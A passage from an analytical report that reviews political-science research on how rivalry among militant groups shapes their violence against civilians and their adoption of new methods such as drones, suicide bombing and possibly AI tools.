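| Killed per attack on civilians | 17.3 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 1.4 |

AQAP and the Islamic State's branch in Yemen directed similar shares of their attacks at civilians, but the Islamic State's branch bombed crowded places and AQAP mostly did not. However, AQAP's execution of 20 prisoners is among the ten deadliest attacks on civilians in the records.

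The Algerian gap is partly due to the dates used. The count starts a year before the GSPC is usually said to have formed, so it includes the worst year of GIA massacres. The GSPC's own numbers are low regardless of the start date. The GSPC was capable of worse violence, since many of its members had fought for the GIA and its ambushes and roadside bombs killed growing numbers of soldiers and police. It gained several thousand fighters and outlived the GIA, which was inactive by 2004. Berlin and Rangazas do not claim that the results apply beyond their two cases, Algeria and Yemen. They also warn that propaganda plays down a group's mistakes.

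### When rivals fight each other

A group may also spare civilians because it needs their help. Polo and Welsh use this to explain the negative relationship between competition and violence mentioned in the last section. They build on a distinction Clint Watts drew in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Deciphering Competition Between al-Qa'ida and the Islamic State* (2016). In escalating competition, groups that are usually far apart try to outdo each other's attacks on a common enemy. In destructive competition, groups in the same territory attack each other.

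When a group already fighting the government starts fighting a rival too, it needs more recruits, food and information from local people. In contested areas it often does not know whom those people favour, so killing some may drive the rest to the other side. The group also has less need to kill civilians to prove its strength, since its battles with the rival already show it. And once several groups use the same brutal method, it shocks people less and no longer makes any of the groups stand out.

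Polo and Welsh tested this on 290 organisations that used terrorism during civil wars between 1970 and 2018. For each organisation in each year, they calculated the share of attacks that hit civilian targets, such as private citizens, businesses, schools and journalists, rather than the government, police or military. They measured competition by whether, and how often, the organisation attacked other non-state groups in the same conflict. Such attacks occurred in 17 percent of the yearly observations. They are excluded from the calculation of the civilian share, so fighting a rival does not automatically lower it.

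The model predicts that 63 percent of attacks hit civilian targets in years without such fighting, compared with 48 percent in years with it. The number of groups in the country made no detectable difference in the same models, which may help explain why earlier researchers who measured competition by counting groups got mixed results.

The share of a group's attacks aimed at civilians can fall simply because the group attacks the government more, so Polo and Welsh also counted attacks on civilians and found fewer of them. One result fits their explanation less well. If groups hold back because they depend on local people, those with a foreign sponsor should hold back less, but they did not. Polo and Welsh reply that a second front strains the resources of all groups in the short term, including those with a sponsor.

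In a month-by-month comparison of Syrian districts between 2013 and 2018, about 60 percent of the Islamic State's attacks hit civilian targets where it was not fighting other groups, and only about 15 percent did where it was. This drop is much larger than the one in the worldwide data, though it rests on only 129 district-months. The Islamic State killed fewer civilians where it and its rival were appealing to the same population, and more where they were not.

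Polo and Welsh use the Taliban to illustrate the puzzle. Attack records suggest that the Taliban became less inclined to target civilians when its fighting with ISKP was most intense. Some observers, however, blamed that rivalry for ISKP's bombing of a Kabul airport gate in August 2021, which killed at least 170 Afghan civilians and 13 American service members. The theory explains the Taliban's conduct better than ISKP's, because ISKP was in the same fight and a mass killing of Afghans was unlikely to win them over.

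### Al-Qaeda did not follow the Islamic State

*How Al-Qaeda Survived the Islamic State Challenge*, by Gartenstein-Ross and Barr, reports that after the Islamic State proclaimed its caliphate in 2014, most analysts thought for a time that al-Qaeda would become irrelevant unless it attacked abroad or copied its rival's brutality. Al-Qaeda did neither on any significant scale and survived.

In *Jihadi Competition and Political Preferences*, Hamming (2017) compared the two movements before and after al-Qaeda disowned the Islamic State in February 2014. He counted attacks and foiled plots in Europe, the United States and Australia in which one of the groups had trained the attackers or stayed in touch with them.

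| Attacks and plots in the West | January 2010 to early February 2014 | February 2014 to June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda | 1 attack, 7 plots | 1 attack, 2 plots |
| Islamic State | none | 18 attacks, 19 plots |

Hamming attributes the Islamic State's turn to attacking the West partly to outbidding. He argues that al-Qaeda hedged by calling for attacks on the West, which reassured militant followers, while its branches concentrated on local wars and tried to win over the people around them. Its leaders called for such attacks ten times before the split with the Islamic State and nine times after it. The leader of its Syrian branch said in 2015 that he had orders not to use Syria as a base for attacks on the West.

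A later article, *The Al Qaeda–Islamic State Rivalry* (Hamming, 2020), concluded that the two groups competed without drawing each other into ever greater violence. It attributes this to a change of method within al-Qaeda that came before the conflict and to the calming influence of scholars close to al-Qaeda. In 2014, for example, after Islamic State suicide bombers killed a long-time ally of al-Qaeda in Syria, the leader of al-Qaeda's branch there wanted to step up the fight. He consulted three respected religious scholars, two advised against it, and the branch decided to respond only when it had to.

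Al-Qaeda's branches do not always hold back. Berlin and Rangazas cite a claim that its branch in the Sahel attacked more civilians to outbid the Islamic State's branch there. Farrell (2020), in *The logic of transnational outbidding*, argues that jihadist groups in different countries can also outbid one another, because they compete for the same supporters abroad. Al-Qaeda's leaders may have preferred restraint for the movement as a whole, while some local commanders, who faced a different audience, did not.

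### How ideology changes the response

Supporters of a Marxist group and supporters of a religious one may tolerate different things. Nemeth (2013), in *The Effect of Competition on Terrorist Group Operations*, therefore measured competition only among groups of the same ideology. He sorted groups active between 1970 and 1997 into religious, nationalist, left-wing and right-wing, and used their attacks within each country to work out how evenly matched they were. His index is

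1/(s₁² + s₂² + … )

where each s is one group's share of that year's attacks by groups of its ideology. Two equal groups score 2. If one of them carries out 90 percent of the attacks, the score is only 1.2, because a weak second group offers little competition.

Nemeth found that groups carried out fewer attacks when the index was higher. His estimate implies that each extra point on the index, equivalent to one more equal rival, roughly halves a group's attacks per year. He suggests that groups with a common goal let others do the work. If several organisations want the same revolution, each will benefit from its success even if others take the risks.

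Part of this result may come from the way Nemeth measured competition. A group that attacks constantly dominates its category, which lowers his competition index, and it will probably attack constantly the next year too, so using the previous year's index does not remove the problem. He also tracks each group's attacks rather than the total, and in the contest formula each group does less when others join, even without restraint.

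Nemeth reports that left-wing groups respond to competition with less terrorism. For religious and nationalist groups, his estimates mostly show competition reducing attacks by less as society's tolerance of violence rises, although he reports that these groups respond with more terrorism where society tolerates violence. For religious groups, the effect turns positive only at a tolerance score of about 1.8, on a scale from −1.1 to 3.2, and there it is no longer statistically significant. Nemeth calls this a weak form of outbidding. He explains the difference between ideologies by saying that left-wing groups see the public as people to convert, while religious groups care more about divine judgment.

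The GSPC and AQAP are both religious groups and both showed restraint, so ideology does not determine how a group responds to a rival. The audience a group depends on may predict restraint better than its beliefs do. A jihadist group that needs villagers to hide and feed it has as much reason to avoid killing them as a Marxist group does.

### Would these groups have held back anyway?

A group can spare civilians for reasons that have nothing to do with its rival. Its leaders may think massacres are wrong, or have learned from experience that they backfire. Security services may have left it unable to carry out large attacks. Conrad and Spaniel argue in their Modern War Institute article that governments may also reduce violence by leaving rivals fewer recruits to fight over, even if no group chooses restraint.

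Berlin and Rangazas make a good case that lack of means does not explain the restraint, because the GSPC and AQAP were both clearly able to kill more people. They do less to rule out leadership and strategy as explanations. The GSPC's founders had left the GIA over its conduct, so they might have avoided massacres even if the GIA had then disappeared. AQAP's leader was advising leniency before the Islamic State had a Yemeni branch. Berlin and Rangazas acknowledge that their theory explains how a restrained group can compete, not why its leaders prefer restraint.

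After the GIA disappeared, the GSPC joined al-Qaeda in 2006, took al-Qaeda's name, and in April 2007 carried out suicide bombings in Algiers that killed more than 30 people. This is what one would expect if the GIA had been holding the GSPC back. But by then the GSPC also had a new leader and a new patron, and it had lost hundreds of members to a government amnesty.

Hamming acknowledges the same difficulty. He traces al-Qaeda's shift to a local focus to a letter that bin Laden wrote in May 2010, almost four years before the split, and claims only that the rivalry reinforced the shift. He also accepts that al-Qaeda had lost many of the people who ran its foreign operations, and that sympathisers in the West were defecting to the Islamic State. He doubts that this explains such a complete halt in those operations, since al-Qaeda still had Western supporters and foreign fighters. His doubt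 is reasonable, but a count of three attacks and plots in over three years doesn't show whether al-Qaeda was unwilling or unable to attack more often.

The Syrian comparison is the best answer to the objection, because the Islamic State had one leadership and one ideology across the country yet behaved differently from one district and month to another. State pressure could also vary locally, but Polo and Welsh account for battle deaths, territorial control and the services the group provided. State pressure also seems unlikely to explain why the Islamic State spared civilians only where its rival was seeking support from the same people.

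Rivalry may not be the cause of this restraint, because commanders choose where to fight. The Islamic State provided services in 11 of the 17 districts where it fought rivals and in only 7 of the other 48. It may have fought hardest for places it meant to govern and treated people there better for that reason. Nemeth's study helps least with this objection, because he measures how often groups attack and not whether they could have attacked more.

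### Rejecting a tool because of a rival

These researchers all studied whom groups attack, not which technologies they adopt. We can infer from their work, though they did not show it, that a group may reject a new tool because using it would look illegitimate or reckless compared with a rival. By the same reasoning, if potential supporters disagree about whether a tool is acceptable, a group can win over the doubters by refusing it, especially after a rival has used it badly.

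Supporters probably press a group less to limit its use of AI than to limit its violence. A massacre kills people whose relatives might have joined or sheltered the group, while a machine-translated sermon harms none of them. Supporters are more likely to object when a tool seems to break a religious rule, as AI-made human faces did to some Islamic State followers, or when it causes the group to kill the wrong people. ISWAP, which generally spares Muslims who are not fighting, would have more to lose than JAS if its weapon hit a village by mistake.

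A group can also refuse a tool in public and use it in private. A commander can consult a chatbot without anyone outside his circle knowing, whereas the GSPC could not have hidden a campaign of massacres for long. Concern for appearances should therefore limit the use of AI in propaganda and conspicuous weapons more than in planning or research. ISKP withdrew its religious ruling on AI but kept its practical advice, which would fit this pattern if ridicule from rivals caused the withdrawal.

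A group can show restraint with AI only if it is able to use it. A group without trained members or reliable internet access has not rejected AI, even if its clerics say it has. Better evidence of restraint would be a group that had the people and money to use AI, tried it, and then gave it up, citing what a rival had done with it.

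## Whether competition leads groups to new tactics and weapons

Competition may lead a group to attack more often with the same rifles and bombs it has always used. To learn about new technology from these rivalries, we need to know whether competition also changes how groups attack. Political scientists have measured this by how shocking the attacks in a country are and how many kinds of attack a group carries out. Both tend to rise with competition, though neither directly measures innovation.

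### Standing out by the kind of attack

A firm with a distinctive product keeps more of its customers when it raises prices than a firm whose product is much like its competitors'. Conrad and Greene (2015), in *Competition, Differentiation, and the Severity of Terrorist Attacks*, apply this to violent groups, arguing that supporters of a group with a distinctive kind of attack should be slower to leave when the government kills its leader or when its campaign stalls. This loyalty matters a lot because violent groups rarely achieve their stated goals. Attacking more often helps less, because most attacks get no news coverage. Rivals can also copy a successful method, and the group that began it then needs another.

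To test this, Conrad and Greene used the Global Terrorism Database to score each country's worst attack in each year from 1981 to 2004. On their scale for targets, a year without attacks scores 0, an attack on infrastructure scores 1, an attack on police, soldiers, officials or other armed groups scores 2, and an attack on civilians scores 3. On their scale for methods, unarmed assaults and attacks on infrastructure score 1, hostage-taking and hijacking score 2, and shootings, bombings and assassinations score 3. They compared these scores with the number of groups across 3,043 country-years, controlling for civil war, democracy, national income, human rights and the average number of past attacks.

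| Change in the number of groups | Odds of a higher score for targets | Odds of a higher score for methods |
|---|---|---|
| One more terrorist group active | +108% | +73% |
| One more rebel group active | +119% | +49% |
| Terrorist groups grew by one more since last year | +18% | +15% |
| Rebel groups grew by one more since last year | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 108 percent increase in the odds would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 68 percent. Conrad and Greene use a lenient 10 percent significance level, but their estimates for the number of active groups would also pass the usual 5 percent test.

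The size of the effect depends a good deal on how Conrad and Greene built the scores. In 45 percent of the country-years there was no attack, and in 41 percent the worst attack hit civilians, so the target scale mostly measures whether a country had any terrorism that year. When they dropped the years without attacks, the effect of one more terrorist group on targets fell from 108 to 52 percent.

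Using the worst attack of the year as the measure also produces part of the result automatically. Suppose each group has a 50 percent chance of attacking civilians in any year, regardless of what other groups do. With one group, the odds that the country sees such an attack are 1 to 1. With two groups, the probability is 75 percent and the odds are 3 to 1, a 200 percent increase without any competition. Controlling for the average number of past attacks should remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

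Conrad and Greene scored countries rather than organisations because more than 41 percent of the attacks in the database have no known perpetrator. They could score individual organisations only in a smaller data set on ethnic political organisations in the Middle East and North Africa, with 1,484 yearly observations. In that data set, one more terrorist group in the country raised the odds that an organisation chose a more severe target by about 8 percent, and one more rebel group raised them by about 26 percent. The direction is the same as in the worldwide data, but the effect of terrorist groups is much smaller. An organisation that the state was targeting with lethal violence had about eleven times the odds of a more severe score. Some of that link must come from states responding to severe attacks, since governments use lethal force against groups that kill.

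The scales rank attacks by how shocking they are, not how novel. A group that carries out its first hijacking scores 2 for method, while one that shoots a mayor, as dozens of groups have done before, scores 3. A group that already bombs markets cannot raise its score, however inventive it becomes. In the plain-language article *Why Terrorists Become More Violent*, Conrad and Greene cited an estimate of up to 1,000 opposition groups in Syria and expected competition there to produce increasingly innovative brutality. Their data are better evidence that competition makes groups more brutal than that it makes them more innovative.

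### More tactics are not always new tactics

Some groups only plant bombs, while others also kidnap, hijack and assassinate. Horowitz, Perkoski and Potter (2017), in *Tactical Diversity in Militant Violence*, argue that groups add tactics under pressure, mainly from government repression and competing groups. A group with several tactics is harder to defend against and can keep operating if the police learn to stop one tactic. But a new tactic distracts members from what the group already does well, and failed missions get members killed or captured. In their theory, groups accept this risk only when the pressure is high enough.

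Perkoski and Potter (2016), in *The Diversification of Militant Violence*, report that groups facing more repression or more terrorist competitors used a wider range of tactics. The evidence comes from the Global Terrorism Database and from data on ethnic political organisations like the data Conrad and Greene used. As a further check, Horowitz and colleagues ran a two-stage model starting from a country's ethnic divisions, presumably because these help to predict how many groups form there. The check works only if ethnic divisions do not affect tactics in other ways, for example by giving governments more reason to repress.

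The Brown Daily Herald's *Watson talk covers pros and cons of tactical diversification* (2015) reports that when Potter presented an early version at Brown University, the political scientist Nicholas Miller objected that it did not account for differences in groups' resources. Resources could produce the same correlation even if groups did not respond to rivals, because a region with plenty of money and recruits can support more groups, and each of them can use more tactics.

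A rise in the count of tactics also does not show that a group is quick to adopt methods few others have tried, though it may show that the group is changing. The categories include armed assault, arson, assassination, hostage-taking, bombing, suicide bombing and hijacking. A group that carries out its first kidnapping and its first arson attack in the same year becomes more diverse by this measure, even though both crimes are far older than the group.

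Dunford (2018), in *Membership Diversity and Tactical Adaptation Within Violent Non-State Organizations*, built a more direct measure from written descriptions of attacks by 75 African armed groups between 1997 and 2016. Software sorted each description into topics, such as the weapon, the target and the situation, and Dunford scored how closely each attack resembled the group's previous 30. Groups whose attacks differed from their earlier ones counted as adaptive. Over 1,672 group-months, groups that used more kinds of tactic in a month were no more adaptive. A finer count, of all the weapons, targets and situations in a group's record so far, was associated with more varied attacks. However, Dunford took both this count and the measure of adaptation from the same descriptions, so some of the link may come from the method.

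Dunford also compares two jihadist groups that had similar outside allies. Abu Sayyaf, in the southern Philippines, had several competitors but used bombs in much the same way for years. Boko Haram had little competition in north-eastern Nigeria, and its splinter group Ansaru did not break away until 2012. Yet from December 2010 Boko Haram kept changing how it used bombs and whom it attacked. If competition were the main reason groups experiment, Abu Sayyaf should have experimented more. Dunford attributes the difference to the mix of knowledge that a group's members bring with them. Repression would also explain the timing, because Boko Haram's first bombings came 17 months after the execution of its leader in July 2009. Two groups cannot settle the question, but the comparison shows that a group can experiment a lot with hardly any rivals.

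### Do violent rivals learn from each other?

Using worldwide data from 1987 to 2005, Phillips (2015) found in *Enemies with Benefits?* that terrorist groups in violent rivalries with one another generally survived longer than others, as might be expected if rivalry taught groups to fight better. He suggests that fighting makes civilians take sides, gives members new reasons to stay, wrecks peace talks that might have ended the group, and inspires innovation. His case studies of Colombia and Northern Ireland illustrate these mechanisms.

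Data on how long groups survive cannot show which mechanism links rivalry to survival. A group could outlast others because its feud spoiled a peace agreement, even if it never changed its weapons. Causation may also run the other way, since a group that lasts for 20 years has more time to make enemies than one that collapses after two.

Phillips notes in *When Militant Groups Attack (Each Other)* that the link also held only between groups with different political goals. Such groups may fight over territory, but they compete less for the same recruits, so the finding gives little support to the idea that competing for the same supporters makes groups learn faster. Rivalry between groups with the same goals did not make them die out sooner, though, and Phillips warns governments not to expect militant groups to destroy each other.

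### Why groups usually stay with what works

Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS. Its brief describes most terrorist groups as conservative about tactics and weapons. They have little money and few trained engineers, and their existing methods frighten people well enough. A mistake can expose a network, lose the group a safe haven or alienate its supporters, and repeated testing gives the security services more chances to notice. Potter said similarly at Brown that militant groups think mostly about surviving the short to medium term and that a failed attack damages their credibility with the public.

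Groups can also lose a method after they have mastered it. The Islamic State spent years improving its car bombs in Iraq and Syria through trial and error. Broekaert and Clarke report that the bombs' quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because many of the skilled engineers had died. Much of the engineers' knowledge was tacit, the kind people learn through practice and cannot fully write down. A group that sends its best technicians to try something new risks losing the methods it already has.

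The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems that these groups are conservative about tactics and weapons. A bomb dropped from a drone would still be counted as a bomb, so the categories would barely reflect one of the larger changes in how they fight. Groups also sometimes keep experimenting after failures. Boko Haram did, even though its devices often exploded too early or not at all.

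Dunford argues that the usual account exaggerates the risk of changing tactics, because most changes are small variations on a method the group already knows. Keeping the same tactics is also risky, since security services learn a group's habits and the public loses interest. In Dunford's data, groups with more varied attacks were more likely to enter negotiations with the government the following month. Broekaert and Clarke describe a typical course of adoption in which groups start with clumsy attempts and refine the method while manufacturers improve the product. Effective use then rises sharply, and governments develop countermeasures. Early failures are normal in this process, but a group still has to survive them.

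### A rule for adopting now

One rule can hold both the reasons to adopt and the reasons for caution. The rule and its numbers are made up for illustration. A group adopts a new tool now if

G > F + p × L

G is the expected gain in support compared with carrying on as before. F is the fixed cost of getting the tool and learning to use it, which depends on the group's adoption capacity (its money, skills and flexibility). The chance that the tool fails is p, and L is the support the group loses if it does. G, F and L need the same unit, such as recruits, in which case F is the number of recruits that the same money and time would otherwise have brought in.

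| Situation | G | F | p | L | F + p × L | Adopt now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | 10 | 4 | 0.3 | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Rival mainly raises the gain | 16 | 4 | 0.3 | 15 | 8.5 | Yes, by a wider margin |
| Rival mainly raises the loss | 14 | 4 | 0.3 | 40 | 16 | No |
| Rival mainly raises the loss, but the tool is more reliable | 14 | 4 | 0.05 | 40 | 6 | Yes |

A rival can raise the gain from adoption because the group may win over people who would otherwise have joined the other side, and because it would lose support if it didn't advance while the rival did. A rival can also raise the loss, because disappointed supporters can switch sides and the rival can mock the failure. Rivalry makes adoption more attractive only if the increase in the gain is larger than p times the increase in the loss. In the third row, the gain is 4 higher than without a rival and the loss is 30 higher.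 The extra expected loss is 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is more than 4, so rivalry makes adoption less attractive. In the last row, p is only 0.05, so the extra expected loss is 1.5 and rivalry favours adoption.

The same rivalry can therefore discourage a group from adopting an unreliable tool and lead it to adopt a reliable one sooner. A better tool would probably also raise G, which would strengthen the effect. If so, rivalry should speed up adoption most once a technology works well, and may slow it before then.

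Rivalry can also lower the gain, because a group that is far behind may expect little from any new tool. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found a small discouragement effect of this kind between Hamas and Fatah. Government pressure can raise G by making the old methods useless, but surveillance and arrests also raise p and L.

The rule leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose G is 14, F is 4, p is 0.3 and L is 30. Adopting now is worth 14 − 4 − 9 = 1, so under the rule the group adopts. But if it lets its rival go first and learns from the rival's mistakes, p might fall to 0.1, and G might fall to 10 because the tool is no longer new. Waiting is then worth 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. If both rivals reason this way, each may hold back for a while, and once one adopts, the other may quickly follow.

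### Drones

Small commercial drones are a useful test because they are recent, their first uses are fairly well dated, and groups with very different aims have adopted them. Rivalry, government pressure and cheap supply could each explain when a group began using them. Cheap supply lowers F for all groups at about the same time, so it should lead groups with and without close rivals to adopt drones at similar times.

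Stalinsky and Sosnow (2017), in *A Decade of Jihadi Organizations' Use of Drones*, name Hezbollah as the first terrorist organisation to use drones, and they report that Hamas had Iranian-made drones and was developing its own. The Islamic State later turned cheap commercial models into weapons on a large scale. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, its first killing with a drone was in October 2016, when explosives hidden inside one killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. In January 2017 it released a propaganda video with nearly a dozen examples of drones dropping munitions. At the peak that spring it carried out 60 to 100 drone bombing runs a month, according to VICE's *How the Islamic State Gets Its Drones*.

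The Islamic State got its drones through ordinary commerce. According to VICE's summary of Rassler's study of the supply chain, *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018), two Bangladeshi brothers appear to have shaped the programme, using companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain, and set up shell companies to order and ship the drones. Broekaert and Clarke describe the programme as new partly because it had no state sponsor, used drones to observe for artillery and car bombs, and featured them prominently in its propaganda.

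Rivalry with al-Qaeda does not explain the timing of the Islamic State's drone attacks well. The two movements split in early 2014, more than two and a half years before the first drone killing. Al-Qaeda's central leaders appear in Stalinsky and Sosnow's survey mainly because they feared American drones. Jaysh al-Fath, a Syrian rebel coalition that included al-Qaeda's local branch, was using drones to film battles, so the Islamic State's rivals could get similar equipment. The bombing runs peaked while coalition forces were driving the Islamic State out of Mosul, which points to military pressure. Rivalry may still help explain why the group filmed the strikes and put them in a video, since supporters choosing between the two movements would see it.

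Mexican cartels seem a better case for rivalry, because they fight each other for territory and smuggling routes. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites figures of 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023. The number rose more than twentyfold in 2021 and, if attacks continued at the same rate through the second half of 2023, roughly doubled in each of the next two years.

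Neither the supply of cheap drones nor long-standing rivalry can explain on its own why the jump came in 2021. Commercial drones had been on sale for years, and the cartels were fighting each other well before 2020. Training in Ukraine is also unlikely to have started the growth in attacks, though it could have improved the cartels' skills later. Press reports in 2025 said that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, but Kempkey and colleagues note that the growth came before those reports.

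The shape of the rise suggests that one or two cartels showed that the method worked and others copied it. A cartel attacked by drone learns about the method immediately and has an obvious reason to want it. But news reports, shared suppliers and hired operators could spread it just as quickly to cartels that had never been attacked this way. These routes cannot be distinguished from national totals, which do not record the attacker or the target. The five attacks in 2020 may also be an undercount if the police and journalists were not yet looking for drones. To test the effect of rivalry, researchers would need to date the first drone attack by each cartel and check whether the enemies of early users followed sooner than other cartels did.

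The Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, allows a closer comparison. The local branches of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State operate in some of the same areas, fight some of the same armies and can buy the same commercial drones. They began fighting each other in earnest around 2020, but armed drones became a regular part of the region's wars only some years later, so the start of their feud did not determine when they adopted drones. Rivalry could still explain how soon one branch followed the other, but so could a fall in prices or a trainer who moved between conflicts, because either would reach both branches at nearly the same time.

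Comparing districts in the Sahel, as Polo and Welsh did in Syria, would be more informative about why the branches adopted drones than comparing the two start dates. If each branch brought in armed drones earlier in districts where it faced the other than in districts where it faced only the army, competition between them would be the more likely reason. Drones appearing first around army bases would instead suggest government pressure.

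## How suicide bombing spread from group to group

Suicide bombing has a longer and better record than armed drones, which came into use too recently for anyone to say with confidence which group learned from which. Researchers know roughly when each group began using suicide bombing, often know who taught it, and can name groups that had every opportunity to adopt the method but didn't. If rivalry sets the pace at which methods spread, its effect should be visible in this record.

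A suicide attack is usually defined as one that kills other people through an act that must also kill the attacker. A fighter who storms a barracks with a rifle may not expect to survive, but the attack does not depend on his death. A group that adopts suicide bombing has to find members for attacks they cannot survive, prepare them differently from other fighters, and justify their deaths to everyone else.

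### From Beirut to Baghdad

Anarchists in the late nineteenth century and Japanese pilots in the Second World War carried out suicide attacks, but modern suicide bombing began in Beirut in December 1981, when a bomber attacked the Iraqi embassy. Hezbollah, a Shiite movement that formed in Lebanon the next year with help from Iranian Revolutionary Guards, ran the first campaign. It attacked an Israeli military post in Tyre in November 1982 and bombed the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983, killing more than 200 Americans. Some later groups cited the barracks attack as one reason they adopted suicide bombing, according to *Terrorism, Signaling, and Suicide Attack* (Hoffman and McCormick, 2004).

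The Tamil Tigers, separatists in Sri Lanka with no religious programme, began their suicide bombing campaign in 1987. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) reports that, by one count, they had carried out 191 suicide attacks by 2003, compared with 224 by all groups in the Middle East combined. They chose attackers from their best-trained members and aimed mostly at politicians and military targets they could not otherwise reach.

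Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller Islamist group, carried out a first wave of bombings between 1993 and 1997. A second wave began in October 2000, a month into the Second Intifada, and this time secular groups took part. The left-wing Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) joined in October 2001, and the Fatah-affiliated al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade joined in January 2002. Between the two waves, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in August 1998.

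Suicide attacks rose most steeply after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Moghadam (2009), in *Motives for Martyrdom*, counted 1,857 suicide attacks worldwide from December 1981 to March 2008, 1,020 of them in Iraq. On average, 1.6 organisations a year used the method between 1981 and 1990, 4.8 between 1991 and 2000, and 14.3 between 2001 and 2007. Innovations often spread like this, slowly at first and then fast. The first few groups may have had different reasons for adopting the method than the dozens that followed after 2001.

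Some groups have also given up suicide bombing. Hezbollah stopped later in the 1980s, when its leaders decided the attacks were achieving less. Palestinian groups turned to rockets after Israel reoccupied most of the West Bank in 2002 and began to wall it off. Schweitzer (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Suicide Bombings in the Second Intifada*, credits Israel with containing the bombings but thinks Palestinian organisations could return to them.

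### The groups that held back

Some of the most accomplished groups of the 1970s adopted suicide bombing late or not at all. The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland from 1969, never adopted it, and neither did ETA, the Basque separatist group in Spain. Fatah adopted it almost two decades after the Beirut bombings.

The Provisional IRA had people who were prepared to die, but its own documents listed the safety of its volunteers among the criteria for a good operation, along with casualties among the security forces, economic damage, publicity, and few civilian deaths. Suicide bombing did not meet the safety criterion because it kills the volunteer. On a few occasions the group forced men to drive bombs to targets by threatening their families, but Horowitz does not count this as adopting suicide bombing because the drivers were neither members nor willing.

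Fatah's difficulty had more to do with who held influence. In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Horowitz explains that Fatah's members had earned their standing through hijackings, kidnappings and remote attacks. A new method would have made their expertise less valuable, and such people have many chances to block change in a large, old organisation.

Political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca offer a different explanation for why the Provisional IRA did not adopt suicide bombing, based on how closely a group is tied to the people around it. A group with no local base, such as al-Qaeda, has nobody nearby to offend. A deeply embedded group, such as Hamas, can lead its society to accept the method. The Provisional IRA was in between and feared that if it killed civilians, it would lose the neighbours who hid it from the police. Horowitz objects that the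 Tamil Tigers were in much the same position, yet used suicide bombing more than any other group. The Provisional IRA could also have attacked soldiers, as the Tigers did.

Rivalry does not explain why the Provisional IRA never adopted suicide bombing either. The group competed first with the Official IRA, from which it had split, and later with the Real IRA, which broke away from it during the peace process. If competition for supporters were enough to make groups adopt suicide bombing, we would expect it to have happened in Northern Ireland.

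### Capacity and contacts

Horowitz used these cases to develop what he calls adoption capacity theory, which holds that a group adopts a new method only if it can supply the money and organisational change the method requires. Almost any group can afford suicide bombing, since the materials cost about $150 by one much-quoted estimate. The organisational demands are heavy, because the group must change how it recruits and trains and accept the loss of members. Horowitz therefore expected young groups without settled habits to adopt it most readily, just as new firms often do better than established ones when an industry changes completely. He also expected groups with links to an earlier user to be more likely to adopt it.

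Earlier researchers had mostly studied groups that used suicide bombing, so they could not show how those groups differed from the ones that did not. Horowitz started with all 823 terrorist groups in a database covering 1968 to 2006. He kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, which removed groups that existed only as a name on a single claim. Of these, 41 had used suicide bombing. He measured each group's age as the number of years between its founding and 2006, so the Provisional IRA scored 37 and Hamas 18. He then used a statistical model to estimate how the chance that a group had used suicide bombing varied with its age, motive, region and whether it had a strong link to al-Qaeda.

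Among groups with a religious motive, younger groups were much more likely to have adopted suicide bombing. Those five years old or younger had a 50 to 60 percent probability of being adopters. The probability fell to 27 percent at fifteen years, 15 percent at twenty-two, and less than 1 percent at fifty-one, the highest age in the data. Among other groups it was about 8 percent for the youngest and 6 percent for the oldest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A strong link to al-Qaeda multiplied the odds of adoption by about six, though the margin of error runs from just above one to almost thirty.

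Groups with nationalist aims were no more likely than others to adopt suicide bombing. This counts against the political scientist Robert Pape's argument that it is mainly a response to foreign occupation. Pape studied only campaigns that used suicide bombing, so his evidence left out the many occupied peoples whose fighters did not use it.

Contacts with other groups mattered even to al-Qaeda, which seemed to have everything it needed. By the mid-1990s it had money, weapons and committed members, but it had mostly financed and trained others. When Osama bin Laden decided to have it carry out a major attack of its own, he sent senior members, including some from the cell in Kenya, to learn from Hezbollah and told them to study the bombing of the Marine barracks. Al-Qaeda's Sunni leaders had deep religious disagreements with the Shiite Hezbollah, which had not carried out a suicide attack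 in years. The visitors brought back the knowledge they used in the 1998 embassy bombings. Horowitz took this account from the official American inquiry into the September 11 attacks.

Hezbollah had passed on tacit knowledge, and the device was the easier part. According to Horowitz, becoming an organisation that asks its members to kill themselves and can replace them afterwards takes the most effort. Hamas probably learned the same way. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, to Lebanon, where they seem to have trained with Hezbollah. There is little first-hand evidence of what happened there, and Horowitz treats the case as tentative.

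Horowitz calls this kind of teaching direct diffusion. In indirect diffusion, a group copies what it has read or heard about. Hamas, for example, modelled its suicide vests on those of the Tamil Tigers. Horowitz mapped the known connections and found that almost every adopter up to the summer of 2006 had a link to an earlier one. Most of the links ran through two hubs, Hezbollah in the 1980s and al-Qaeda from the 1990s.

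The map is less conclusive than it looks. Anyone who followed the news after 1983 had heard of the Beirut bombing, so an indirect link does little to distinguish the groups that adopted suicide bombing from those that did not. The Provisional IRA, which did not adopt it, also studied other groups, including ETA and the Palestine Liberation Organization, the umbrella body that Fatah dominated. Direct training is much better evidence, but a group may seek training because it has already decided to adopt. Horowitz accepts that this can happen, but answers that a group would not seek a teacher unless there were something to learn. That is a sound argument that teaching helps, though it does not explain why the group wanted to learn.

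### Whether age measures flexibility

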